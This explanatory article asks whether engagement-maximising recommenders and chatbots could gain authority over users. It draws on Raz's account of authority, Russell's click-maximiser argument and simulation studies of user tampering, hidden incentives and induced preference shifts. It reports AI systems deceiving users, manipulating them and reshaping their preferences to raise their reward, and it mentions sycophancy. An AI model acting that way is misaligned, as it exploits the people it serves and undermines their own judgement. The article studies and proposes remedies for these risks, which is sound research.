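# Could an AI that maximises engagement gain authority over people?

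## What it would mean for an AI to gain authority over people

Software chooses much of what people see online. A video site picks the next video, a news app orders the headlines, and a chatbot writes a reply. The companies behind these services often judge the software by whether people click, how long they watch, how often they return, and whether they press the thumbs-up button. Such measurable use of a service is called engagement.

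An engagement score depends on what people do, so maximising it favours outputs that change people's behaviour in ways that raise the score. This influence would grow into authority if people stopped weighing matters for themselves and took the system's word as enough.

### Programs scored on human behaviour

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a user sees. A common measure of its success is the click-through rate, the share of an item's showings that end in a click. For example, 100 clicks from 1,000 showings is a rate of 10%. An optimiser is a system that chooses its actions, or is trained, to raise a given score, so a recommender that ranks items by their expected clicks is one kind of optimiser.

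Many optimisers learn by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions and the training procedure adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. A recommender's actions are recommendations, and its reward may be a click. A chatbot's actions are replies, and its reward often comes from a reward model, a second model that developers train to predict human ratings so that it can score far more replies than people could read. Training on approval carries a known risk of sycophancy, a tendency to put agreeing with or flattering users ahead of accuracy.

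Clicks and ratings are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what somebody wants, such as usefulness. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, point out that technical writers often treat "maximising relevance for the user" and "maximising the click-through rate" as the same goal, although the two can differ. A click shows that an item was rewarding enough to click, but not why. The meaning of a proxy also varies with the service. A user who leaves a search engine quickly has probably found the right page, so leaving counts as success, whereas social networks do not seem to aim for short visits.

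A 2012 experiment by Hensinger, Flaounas and Cristianini illustrates the gap. They trained a program to predict, from titles and short descriptions, which of two articles from the same section of the same news site on the same day drew more clicks. They then used it to rank 33 news outlets by their appeal to the BBC's audience. The Daily Mirror, the Daily Mail and the Sun all ranked above the BBC, even though these readers had chosen to visit the BBC. Burr and colleagues suggest that the program had learned what readers cannot resist, which may differ from what they want. Another possibility is that the appeal of headlines is only a small part of why people choose a news outlet.

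### The decision rule and a worked example

Burr and colleagues' framework for such cases starts from what they call an intelligent software agent, which is any program that has a model of its environment, uses the model to act towards a goal, and updates the model from the results. They focus on cases where the environment includes a person and the program's reward depends on what that person does. The program chooses an action, such as showing a particular video. The user's response determines the program's reward and reveals something about the user's knowledge and preferences. The program then updates its model and chooses again.

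Burr and colleagues describe the choice with the standard rule of decision theory. Let *s* be the present state of the environment, *a* an action open to the agent, and *s′* a state that might follow. The agent has a probability P(*s′* | *a*, *s*) for each such state and attaches a utility, or numerical value, U(*a*, *s′*) to it. The expected utility of the action is the sum over all the states that might follow:

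EU(*a*, *s*) = Σ P(*s′* | *a*, *s*) × U(*a*, *s′*)

The agent computes this total for every action in the available set A and takes the one with the highest. Google's advertising auction works in nearly the same way. While a page loads, software combines what each advertiser would pay for a click with an estimate of the chance that this user will click.

The same rule applies to the user, who also has options, beliefs about their consequences, and values. Mathematically, the two sets of values need not agree. As an invented example, suppose a news app can show one of two headlines. Readers click the honest headline 10% of the time, and each click is worth +1 to the reader on some scale of usefulness. The clickbait headline promises something the article does not contain. Readers click it 15% of the time, and each click is worth −0.2 because it wastes their time. The same calculation can be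 done with other numbers.

| Per 1,000 showings | Honest headline | Clickbait headline |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 100 | 150 |
| Value to the reader per click | +1 | −0.2 |
| Total value to readers | +100 | −30 |

If a click is worth 1 to the optimiser and anything else 0, showing the honest headline has an expected utility of 0.10 and showing the clickbait has 0.15. The optimiser therefore selects the clickbait, and its readers end up 130 points worse off than they could have been. The program is working correctly, because its score counts only clicks and not the value readers get.

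Readers may learn from disappointment. If that cuts the clickbait's click rate to 8%, the honest headline gets 100 clicks to the clickbait's 80, and the optimiser switches back to the honest one. Whether this happens depends partly on the period over which the score is measured. A myopic optimiser maximises only the next response, so trust it will lose next month doesn't affect its choice. That loss does matter to a long-horizon optimiser, which maximises the total over many future interactions. But a long-horizon optimiser can also raise its score by changing readers now so that they click more later, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that a click-maximiser would do this.

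### The routes to influence

Burr and colleagues classify the ways a program can steer a user by which part of the user's decision the program affects. Their three main types are coercion, deception and persuasion, and they divide persuasion into trading and nudging.

A program coerces people by removing an option or attaching a condition to it. Mild examples are a promotional video that users cannot skip to reach the information they came for, and a service that demands personal data in return for access. Whether a condition is coercive can be disputed. In a German antitrust case against Facebook, regulators considered whether the company was using people's fear of social isolation to extort their consent to data collection, or merely setting terms that they were free to refuse.

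Deception leaves the user's options in place but makes the user misjudge their value. Examples include clickbait and pop-ups that warn of a nonexistent virus. A deceived user, such as a reader who clicks on a misleading headline, may be reasoning well from false premises.

Burr and colleagues define persuasion as any influence that uses neither coercion nor deception. In ordinary usage, persuasion means changing someone's beliefs or choices through what one communicates. Their definition excludes lies, which can be very persuasive in the ordinary sense, but includes discounts and default settings, which few people would call persuasion.

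Trading is persuasion by reward. The program offers something the user values in return for behaviour that raises its score. For example, a news site gets clicks by showing people the articles they will find most useful. Both sides gain, and a user choosing from millions of videos may gain a great deal. But the user's benefit is still a means to a higher score, so the program may recommend a paid video that earns more over a free one that would suit the user better.

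Nudging influences choices through predictable biases without changing the options or their payoffs, for instance by placing an item first, selecting it in advance or attaching an emotional association to it. A nudge may help the user, like a well-timed reminder to go to bed, or may lead to a choice the user would have rejected on reflection. Software can also tailor the nudge to the person. In online studies with 3.5 million people, Matz and colleagues found in 2017 that advertisements matched to a person's extraversion or openness to experience drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or untailored ones. Those are upper figures for small commercial decisions, and they are weak evidence of how tailoring affects deeply held beliefs.

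Manipulation does not fit into a single category of this scheme. The word usually refers to influence that bypasses or exploits weaknesses in a person's judgement, which would include most deception and many nudges, but there is no agreed definition. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found that existing definitions use different combinations of incentive, intent, covertness and harm. For example, when a country changes its organ-donor form so that people must opt out instead of opting in, registrations rise sharply, largely because people leave the default in place. This is manipulation under a definition that requires only bypassed deliberation, but may not be under one that also requires harm.

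### Changes in the user, and the loops behind them

The effects described so far change the user's choices but not the user. Burr and colleagues use the term "second-order effects" only for lasting changes in the person, which can be an unintended result of long use. In the notation above, the user's P (their beliefs about the world) or U (what they value) may change. A preference shift is a change in what a user likes or wants as a result of using a system. Burr and colleagues' main example of a change in U is behavioural addiction, where repeated reward leads to compulsive use.

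The proposed mechanism is positive feedback, in which a change in one part of a system increases another part, which then strengthens the original change. Someone with mild political views clicks on an article that suits them. The recommender offers more like it, the reader takes this selection as a fair sample of opinion and becomes a little more partisan, and their next clicks lead the recommender to suggest more partisan articles. In compulsive use, the reward of finding something pleasing brings the user back, and each return visit supplies more data on what pleases them. Negative feedback damps the change instead. For example, when a search engine answers a question, the user's need is satisfied and the interaction ends.

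These loops were largely conjecture when Burr and colleagues described them. They judged the evidence on addiction insufficient, and the evidence they cited on political polarisation was mixed. Boxell and colleagues had found in 2017 that polarisation in the United States was growing fastest among the groups least likely to use the internet, with larger increases among people over 75 than among those aged 18 to 39. That finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that recommender systems are the main cause of polarisation, though they may still contribute to it.

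### Influence without intention

This account doesn't require a program to be conscious or to intend to influence anyone. Carroll and colleagues say a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward in training. The system can find such behaviour by trial and error. Even a simple A/B test, in which a company shows two versions of a page to different users and keeps the one that scores better, can lead to an effective trick that nobody thought of. Google used such tests to choose the colour of its links from as many as 41 shades of blue, and a test like that can identify the best-scoring shade without showing why it scored better.

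Carroll and colleagues define intent in AI systems without reference to minds. A system has intent to perform a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This definition separates systematic patterns from accidents. The researchers add that having intent in this sense implies nothing about a system's moral status and does not relieve its designers of responsibility.

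A system with an incentive to influence people may still not do so. It may have too little data or capacity to find the influence that would raise its reward, or training may have settled on some other strategy. It may also have hardly any power over people in the first place. A longer horizon gives a system more opportunity to influence people. Carroll and colleagues note that no recommender can make a user addicted in a single step, but a capable one could change a user over many steps. We therefore have to observe what a system did, because we can't infer it from what its reward favours.

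### From influence to authority

Influence is any effect a system has on what a person believes, wants or does. Authority is narrower. A system has it when people take its word as sufficient reason to believe or act, in place of their own judgement. The idea that authority replaces a person's own judgement comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz described the problem as how subjecting one's will to another's could be justified.

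Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, explains Raz's answer with the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member might have had her own reasons for and against the toys. If she accepts the board's authority, the rule replaces those reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. Raz calls a reason that does this pre-emptive. It is also content-independent, since she would have had the same sort of reason to comply if the board had decided the other way. Its scope is limited, so a rule about water toys does not cancel the reasons for throwing an inflatable ring to a swimmer in trouble.

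Raz also set conditions for legitimate authority. The main one, the normal justification thesis, is that people do better at acting on the reasons that already apply to them if they follow the authority than if they try to work things out directly. The matter must also be one where getting it right is more important than deciding for oneself. A further thesis is that an authority should base its decisions on the reasons that already apply to the people it directs. An engagement optimiser does not fit this last requirement well, because it selects its output by expected clicks. These match the reader's reasons only as far as clicks are a good proxy for them, and in the headline example they are not.

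Darwall (2011) argues in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* that getting better results by following someone's directions is the wrong kind of reason for that person to have authority. One might grow richer by doing whatever a gifted investor recommends, but the investor would still have no right to give orders.

That dispute is about legitimacy, but people can defer to something whether or not they should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes legitimate authority from de facto authority. A state has de facto authority when it keeps order and people generally obey it because many of them think it is entitled to obedience. Whether an AI could gain authority over people is first a question about de facto authority. The same entry separates practical authority, which gives reasons for action, from theoretical authority, which gives reasons for belief,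 as a doctor's diagnosis does. A chatbot could in principle acquire either kind. Users might believe what it tells them about history, or let it decide whether they should quit their job.

Raz extended his account to belief. In a 2009 passage quoted in McMyler's *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* (2014), he wrote that to benefit from an expert one must take the advice and let it "pre-empt my own assessment of the evidence". McMyler doubts that pre-emption carries over so neatly from action to belief, and he distinguishes following someone from deferring to them. Someone who copies a neighbour's gardening methods is not obeying the neighbour, because the neighbour has not told them to do anything. If the neighbour says "prune in March" and the gardener believes it on the neighbour's word, that looks much more like authority. A news feed fits this standard poorly because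 it places one item above another without telling the user anything. A chatbot that answers in sentences fits better, although it is doubtful that it can issue a directive in the full sense Raz had in mind. McMyler also quotes the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's remark that we may let a loved one's request override our other reasons without regarding that person as an authority. Similarly, people who do what a companion chatbot asks because they are fond of it may not regard it as an authority.

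People can also rely on a machine without deferring to it. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that people do not usually treat calculators and clocks as authorities in the way they treat a doctor. They trust such devices as far as experience has shown them to work, and an owner whose washing machine keeps underestimating its finishing time soon stops believing the display. Lack and colleagues argue that a chatbot's fluent language makes it seem able to reason, and that people find it worth deferring to when it seems to reason better than they do. Their argument is conceptual, not experimental, though they cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI-written search summaries click through to check the source. This suggests deference, but a person who wants a quick answer to an unimportant question may skip the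 check without handing over their judgement.

Whether it is a mistake to hand over one's judgement depends on the system. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers the argument that people should fully replace their own judgement with that of a reliably more accurate system, because mixing in their own opinion will tend to make the result worse. He rejects it because AI systems are opaque and show few of the signs, such as hesitation, by which people notice that a human expert has reached the limits of their knowledge. He proposes instead that people give a reliable system's output heavy weight alongside their own reasons. They should withhold deference when the question lies outside the system's proven domain, when there are signs of bias or repeated error, when a comparably reliable source disagrees, or when they have evidence that the system probably did not take into account.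 A user who keeps deferring in these circumstances has let the system's output replace their own judgement.

### Three tests

These distinctions yield three questions to put to any case:

1. Did the system change what people did? The comparison is with what they would have done without it, so a large number of clicks does not answer the question by itself.
2. Did it change what people believed or wanted? Here the evidence has to show a difference in the person, preferably one that lasts after they have left the service.
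3. Did people come to defer to it? Signs would be that they act on its word against their own evidence, give up checking where they used to check, or ask its permission. Researchers have looked for the last of these in conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude under the name authority projection, a user's treatment of an AI as a superior whose judgement or permission settles matters.

A positive answer to one question does not imply a positive answer to the others. An unskippable advertisement changes behaviour but may not change beliefs. A persuasive message can change beliefs by giving people arguments to weigh for themselves, which is nearly the opposite of deference. People may also defer to a system simply because it is usually right, in which case maximising engagement may not have caused the deference.

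Engagement and deference could nevertheless reinforce each other. A user who takes a chatbot's word as final has less reason to look elsewhere and more reason to come back, so a score based on return visits would reward whatever produced that attitude. Trading seems the most likely way for this to begin, because useful answers build up a record that people then rely on. Coercion and deception seem less likely, since coercion gets compliance without trust and deception puts trust at risk once people discover it.

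The clickbait headline passes only the first test. It gets 50 more clicks per 1,000 showings than the honest one, but the example doesn't cover what readers believed or wanted afterwards. We would have evidence of deference if a reader had good reason to doubt the story but believed it anyway because the app had put it at the top.

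## Russell's click-through maximiser: the argument that it would change what users want

In the clickbait example, the optimiser picked the headline that suited its score, and readers' tastes stayed the same. In *Human Compatible* (2019), a book on the control of AI systems, Stuart Russell argued that a system built to maximise clicks, such as the algorithm behind a social media feed, would change users' tastes. He wrote that "the solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than simply to show people whatever they like to click on. Philosophies of Life's *Algorithms That Change Us* quotes the passage, in which Russell also remarks that these algorithms are not particularly intelligent but directly influence billions of people.

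### The premises

His argument needs four premises:

1. The system earns reward when users click.
2. It can get more clicks from users whose choices are easy to predict.
3. What users see can change what they want, and can make them more predictable.
4. A learning algorithm finds and repeats the actions that raise its reward.

If all of these are true, the algorithm will learn to show people items that make them more predictable.

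An invented example shows why a site can get more clicks from predictable visitors. The site shows one item per visit. Each visitor is in the mood for either sport or politics, and clicks only on an item that matches. If both moods are equally likely, the site can expect at most 50 clicks from 100 visits. If visitors want politics nine times out of ten, the site can show politics every time and expect 90. Predictability doesn't always help, since a visitor who never clicks on anything is also perfectly predictable.

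The conclusion also depends on two conditions that Russell's short passage doesn't state. First, the reward has to include clicks that come after the user has changed, because a system scored only on the next click can't raise its score by making a user easier to please next week. Second, changing users has to produce more clicks than serving the tastes they already have. Most of the later dispute is about whether real systems meet these conditions.

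Russell's argument doesn't require users to trust the recommender. Someone whose feed has made them want more political scandal may still judge every article for themselves. So if Russell is right, a system could change what people want without having any authority over them.

### Whether extreme users are easier to predict

The four premises do not mention politics, and they would apply equally to a feed that turned a casual sports fan into a devoted follower of one club. Russell reaches politics by adding an empirical claim, that people with more extreme political views are more predictable in what they click. He says the consequences include the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO. If committed centrists were the most predictable users, the same reasoning would imply that the algorithm pushes everyone towards the centre.

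The evidence on this claim is mixed. In *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) review research on how recommenders affect political views and report that strong partisans seem more likely than moderates to engage with content from the opposite side. In one study they mention, people who visited white supremacist sites were twice as likely to look at the New York Times online that month as people who read Yahoo! News. This counts against the idea that extremists click only on content from their own side. Still, a partisan who clicks on nearly all political news, from either side, may be very easy to predict. There is also some evidence that committed conservatives who read the New York Times choose articles that fit their views. Settling the question would require comparing how accurately a recommender predicts the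 clicks of extreme and moderate users.

### Why the horizon matters

Suppose a feed shows a user one item at a time, either varied content or outrage content. The user clicks on varied content with probability 0.5 every time. Outrage content is less appealing at first, and the user clicks on each of the first three outrage items with probability 0.4. By then the user has acquired a taste for it, and the probability rises to 0.8 from the fourth item on. These numbers are invented. The table gives the expected number of clicks if the feed shows only one kind of content.

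| Items shown | Varied content | Outrage content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.8 |

Each of the first three outrage items gets 0.1 fewer clicks than varied content would, and each later one gets 0.3 more. The fourth therefore makes up for the first three, and every item after it adds a net gain. An optimiser that maximises clicks over the next one or three items will show varied content, while one that maximises clicks over the next ten will show outrage.

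Many reinforcement learning systems have no fixed end point. They use a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, and multiply a reward by γ for each step of delay. A click two steps away is worth γ² times as much as a click now, and if γ = 0, only the next click counts. In an endless version of the example, varied content is worth 0.5 at every step, while outrage content is worth 0.4 at every step plus another 0.4 from the fourth step on. Outrage content beats varied content when 0.4 + 0.4γ³ is greater than 0.5, which happens when γ is above about 0.63.

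The result also depends on users staying. If a third of them left for good after the third outrage item, the expected total over ten items would fall to about 4.9, slightly below the total for varied content.

A myopic system, which maximises only the next click, can still change the user's tastes. Systems that learn by trial and error sometimes show items at random to test how users respond. If a myopic system happened to show this user three outrage items, the user's taste would change, and from then on outrage would be the best way to get the next click. The system would keep exploiting the change even though it had not planned it.

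### Hidden incentives

Russell's argument gives a reason to expect this behaviour but does not establish which learning algorithms would produce it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) investigated that question experimentally in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They start with a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can improve its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. A recommender can cause such a shift by driving some types of user away or altering the interests of those who stay.

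Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "revealed" to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the rewarded behaviour more often than chance, and "hidden" otherwise. For example, a recommender may benefit from losing its unpredictable users, but a myopic training method can hide this incentive because it doesn't count the later benefit.

The researchers built simple tests to see which training methods keep such incentives hidden. In one, a program repeatedly plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but makes the next round worth one point less. So cooperating is an investment, like the first three outrage items. A program trained only on its present reward should defect every time.

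Programs trained in the ordinary way did so. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many copies of a program learn in parallel and, at intervals, copies of high scorers replace the lowest-scoring 20%. With large populations the programs often learned to cooperate, even though each copy still trained only on immediate reward. This was partly because the selection step worked over a longer period than the training of any one copy, so it favoured copies whose earlier moves had set up good later rounds. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, also failed in three of five runs without any selection step, because the program's last move was correlated with its current one.

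This matters for real companies because they also select among versions of their software. A firm that tries several recommenders and keeps the one with the best monthly figures does by hand something like what population-based training does automatically. It could end up with a system that is programmed to pursue only immediate results but behaves in ways that improve the monthly figures.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where a reader's interest in a topic always grows when the recommender puts an article about it at the top. Readers become more or less loyal depending on how much the top article interests them. Over 20 trials, population-based training produced accurate recommenders sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of reader. The extra change appeared only in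 recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, which suggests that a system has to be fairly good at its task before it can exploit the incentive. The researchers emphasise that they built these shifts into the simulation. The experiment shows that the choice of training method can accelerate the shifts, but it doesn't measure how changeable real readers are.

### User tampering

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2023, first circulated in 2021), Kasirzadeh and Evans analyse the problem as a chain of causes. They imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for both, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The next click therefore depends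 on opinions and interests that the recommender cannot observe. Its recommendations may alter those opinions, which affect later clicks, and the recommender is rewarded for clicks.

In their terminology, user tampering is learnable if a system can raise its reward through that chain. To determine whether the system actually exploits it, they compare its recommendations with those the same training process would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on people's opinions. If the recommendations differ, the system is exploiting user tampering. This test distinguishes a recommender that changes people because doing so raises its reward from one that changes them as a by-product of giving them what they click on.

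Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that shows a user 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. There are five kinds of user. The "strong left" user, for instance, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. They added one psychological rule, loosely based on research into polarisation on social media. When users see articles from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on articles from their own, up to a maximum of 75%.

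The researchers trained the recommender with Q-learning. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the session trying out centrist and left-wing articles. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on. In the second half it went back to left-wing articles, which the users now preferred more strongly. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Under the rule, it could not polarise the centrist user, so it followed that user's existing tastes. It went through the same three phases with types of user it had not encountered in training.

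The middle phase matters most because the system showed left-wing users a run of right-wing articles, giving up clicks for a while to get more later. A system that only gave people what they were likely to click on would not do this.

It is less clear how much the recommender gained by tampering. A crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the source that had done best so far, earned similar total rewards. Tampering was therefore unnecessary for a good score in this simulation, and a designer could have avoided it with little loss of reward. But when Kasirzadeh and Evans repeated the training, it kept producing recommenders that tampered, so a small advantage was apparently enough.

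A designer could also seek such effects deliberately. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, trained simulated recommenders with rewards for moving political opinion in a chosen direction. Sparr says the thesis is not meant to prove that this is happening now, or even that current methods make it possible.

### Measuring a shift in preferences

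To avoid changing its users' preferences, a company needs to know how a new recommender would change them. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, proposed a way to estimate this before the recommender is released.

Carroll and colleagues model a user's preferences at time *t* as a list of numbers, *u*ₜ, and the item the user chooses as another list, *x*ₜ. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the user's engagement with the item, written *x*ₜ·*u*ₜ, which is high when the item suits the preferences. At each step the user sees a selection of items and tends to choose those with higher engagement, and the preferences may then change. A company can observe the choices but not the preferences, so the researchers trained a neural network on records of past selections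 and choices to infer preferences and forecast how they would change under a different recommender.

The researchers tested this on simulated users because they could check the answers only in simulation. They represented preferences as directions on a circle and started all the users near 130 degrees. Users gradually adopted more "convenient" preferences, ones they expected the feed to satisfy, while giving some weight to the preferences they already had. The researchers also built in Russell's premise about predictability by making users' choices less random around 80 and 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users there.

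People's tastes also change without any recommender, so the researchers needed a baseline. Ideally they wanted to know how someone's preferences would develop if that person had access to all content and could take it all in. As a substitute, they used the preferences that users developed when the recommender offered items at random, and called these changes natural preference shifts. They then defined the distance between the actual shift and a "safe" one, such as the natural shift:

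D = Σ E[*x*ₜ·*u*ₜ − *x*ₜ·*u*ₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

*u*ₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is the preferences the user would have had in the safe case, E is an average over the possible outcomes, and Σ is a sum over time. If an item scores 0.9 with the user as they are now and 0.2 with the user as they would have been in the safe case, it adds 0.7 to the distance. A large total means the feed suits its users mostly because it has changed them.

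To compare recommenders, Carroll and colleagues measured engagement under users' current, initial and natural preferences, and summed the three scores. They trained the penalised recommenders on this sum and the others on engagement under current preferences alone.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
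| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by the usual measure, but what it showed users was worth roughly nothing by the preferences they had started with. Its total was 35% below that of the myopic recommender, which was 40% below that of the long-horizon recommender with the penalty. The 40% gap is less surprising because the penalised system was trained on the total used for the comparison. The 35% gap is more informative because neither of the two systems it compares was trained on that total.

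Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed their environment so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and that systems in real settings may not do so. Real people's tastes also depend on much more than what they expect their feed to offer.

### Shifts without planning

In the same simulation, the myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction as the long-horizon one, only less strongly. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, give a mathematical account of how a system with no plan at all could do this. In their model, people move towards content they like and away from content they dislike. If *p* is the user's preferences, *q* the recommended item and η the size of each step, the new preferences are

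*p* + η(*p*·*q*)*q*

rescaled to their original length. The quantity *p*·*q* is the user's affinity for the item, and it runs from −1 to 1.

If the system repeatedly recommends the same item, the preferences of any user who likes it even slightly will converge on it. By Dean and Morgenstern's formula, with a step size of 0.1, a starting affinity of 0.2 rises to about 0.47 after ten recommendations and about 0.96 after thirty. Under these assumptions, it is almost trivial for the system to get high ratings, because users come to like whatever it keeps showing them. The model leaves out boredom, which has the opposite effect, and Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people tire quickly of very similar recommendations.

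Results of this kind make preference change weaker evidence for Russell's explanation. If simple repetition can change people, a change in users' tastes does not show that an algorithm learned to produce it. Facebook (2021) described a theoretical model of a related problem, the conditions under which a recommender amplifies preferences that have already drifted towards harmful items.

### The search for real-world evidence

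In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Zach Freitas-Groff, writing as zdgroff (2021), asked *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* He accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell described, but doubted that existing ones did. Making people more predictable seemed hard to him, and he expected any gain from it to be swamped by noise and by the much larger gain from showing people what they would already click on. He also distinguished changing what people want from informing them about what is available. Someone who keeps watching a channel that YouTube introduced them to may have discovered something that suited them all along.

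None of the replies cited a study that measured the effect. One commenter pointed out that Facebook had used reinforcement learning to manage its notifications. This could in theory create the incentive, but it was unclear whether a myopic method would have worked just as well. Another argued that news organisations already change people's political outlook, so an algorithm that steers people to those organisations would too. Freitas-Groff replied that most of the evidence for this was anecdotal, and that the news might be giving people information or misinformation without changing their preferences.

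The most serious challenge came from a commenter called reallyeli, who offered a simpler explanation. People click on extreme political content, so a click-maximiser shows it to them. They may then become more extreme and click on more of it, even if the algorithm was not trained to seek those later clicks. The commenter suggested testing whether an algorithm would choose an item that people are likely to click on or one that fewer people click on but that polarises those who do. The outrage example offers the same choice, because outrage content starts with fewer clicks than varied content (0.4 against 0.5), so only an algorithm that benefits from the later change has a reason to choose it. If outrage content had attracted more clicks from the start, both explanations would predict the same feed. The simulated recommender of Kasirzadeh and Evans passed a test much like this one, but no one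 in the discussion knew of a deployed system that had.

Later reviews have found evidence for parts of the process. Stray and colleagues divide it into three links: what people engage with affects what the recommender shows them, what they see affects what they think, and what they think affects what they engage with. They conclude that each link probably exists in some form, but that the effects tend to be small or to vary with context. Studies have measured the links in such different ways that their combined results are not evidence for a complete loop. Average effects could hide large effects in a few people, or small ones that accumulate over years. Field experiments on Facebook and X have since tested some of these links on real feeds.

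Two other studies are more relevant to the question but do not settle it. One, reproduced in HackerNoon's *Ensuring Ethical AI*, examined more than 50,000 Amazon users and found that a measure of how hard it is for people to change their preferences had risen over time. But the method of calculating the measure skewed the sample, so the result may not hold for Amazon's customers in general. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. The recommender learned from what people did during the campaign, and their feeds and engagement remained different after it ended. A real system therefore turned a brief change in behaviour into a lasting one, but the campaign started the change, and the recommender may have discovered interests that people already had.

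Users may also resist. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes ignore recommendations to protect their original preferences. In the long run, recommendations can stop directly affecting these users' opinions. This is another simulation that assumes how users think, and here the assumption favours the user.

### Longer horizons in commercial use

Russell's description of systems that maximise click-through was already out of date for some platforms when he published it. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), YouTube moved from click-through rate to watch time and session length around 2011 or 2012. His argument still applies, since a system can also increase viewing time by changing what people like to watch. How far ahead a system optimises matters more, and practice has moved towards the longer horizon on which his argument depends. Carroll and colleagues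 wrote in 2022 that recommenders had traditionally optimised for the short term, but that interest in using reinforcement learning for long-term engagement was growing, with notable work at YouTube and Meta.

Pinterest, a site where people collect images called pins, is a recent example. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) describe a method that the company now uses in its home feed, related pins, search and notifications. Ideally they would maximise the discounted sum Σ γᵗRₜ, where Rₜ is 1 if the user returns within a set time after recommendation *t* and 0 otherwise. They found this impractical to do directly because return visits are infrequent and come late, and it is hard to tell which recommendation led to a return. Full reinforcement learning also needs a lot of interaction data and has to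 choose from an enormous number of items.

The engineers therefore looked for behaviour within a single session that predicts whether people come back. They studied users who had been active on at most one day a week for two weeks. About 4% of them were active on at least three days a week over the next two weeks. Saving pins and exploring deeply from one pin to related ones predicted this change. Light browsing across many categories predicted the opposite, once the engineers had adjusted for how much each person had seen. The new method credits a recommendation with the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow it in the session, and treats pins that people open and abandon within a second as a bad sign. In live A/B tests, it increased engagement and retention.

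Pinterest's method encourages recommendations that lead people into what Wang and colleagues call a "rabbit hole". It also discourages items that attract a click and then disappoint, as one would expect from a longer horizon. But the trials measured behaviour, so the increase in return visits could mean that people's tastes had changed or that Pinterest had become better at finding what they already liked.

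Reinforcement learning proper is also advancing. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes a recommender trained to maximise its discounted reward over a whole session. The recommender did better than conventionally trained systems on every estimate of long-term value, and only modestly worse on standard retrieval measures. But a session is far shorter than the months over which someone's politics might change.

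### Remedies and what they cost

The obvious remedy is to keep recommenders myopic, so that they optimise only for immediate engagement. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, this reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.71, and users' preferences still shifted. Experiments by Krueger and colleagues also suggest that a later selection step can bring the long-term incentive back. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by rotating programs among separate copies of the environment, so that no program would benefit from a change it had caused. This worked well in the simple tests but failed in the simulated news site.

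Another approach restricts the objective so that the system isn't rewarded for engagement it gains by changing people. One version rewards a recommender for the clicks predicted by a fixed model of the user's original tastes, rather than for the user's actual clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that someone who became interested in politics independently of the recommender would still see little political content, because the model would be out of date. They suggest a compromise in which the part of the system that represents the user stays myopic, while the parts that represent other interests, such as those of content creators, can plan ahead.

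Penalties for unsafe shifts let the system plan but discourage it from changing users much. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the penalty cut the long-horizon recommender's engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. That was 8% below the myopic system, so a company would lose more engagement than it had gained from planning. It would also have to estimate preferences that it cannot observe. The researchers' estimates, made with a neural network, ranked the recommenders in the right order but gave the unpenalised long-horizon system, which shifted people most, a total of 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33.

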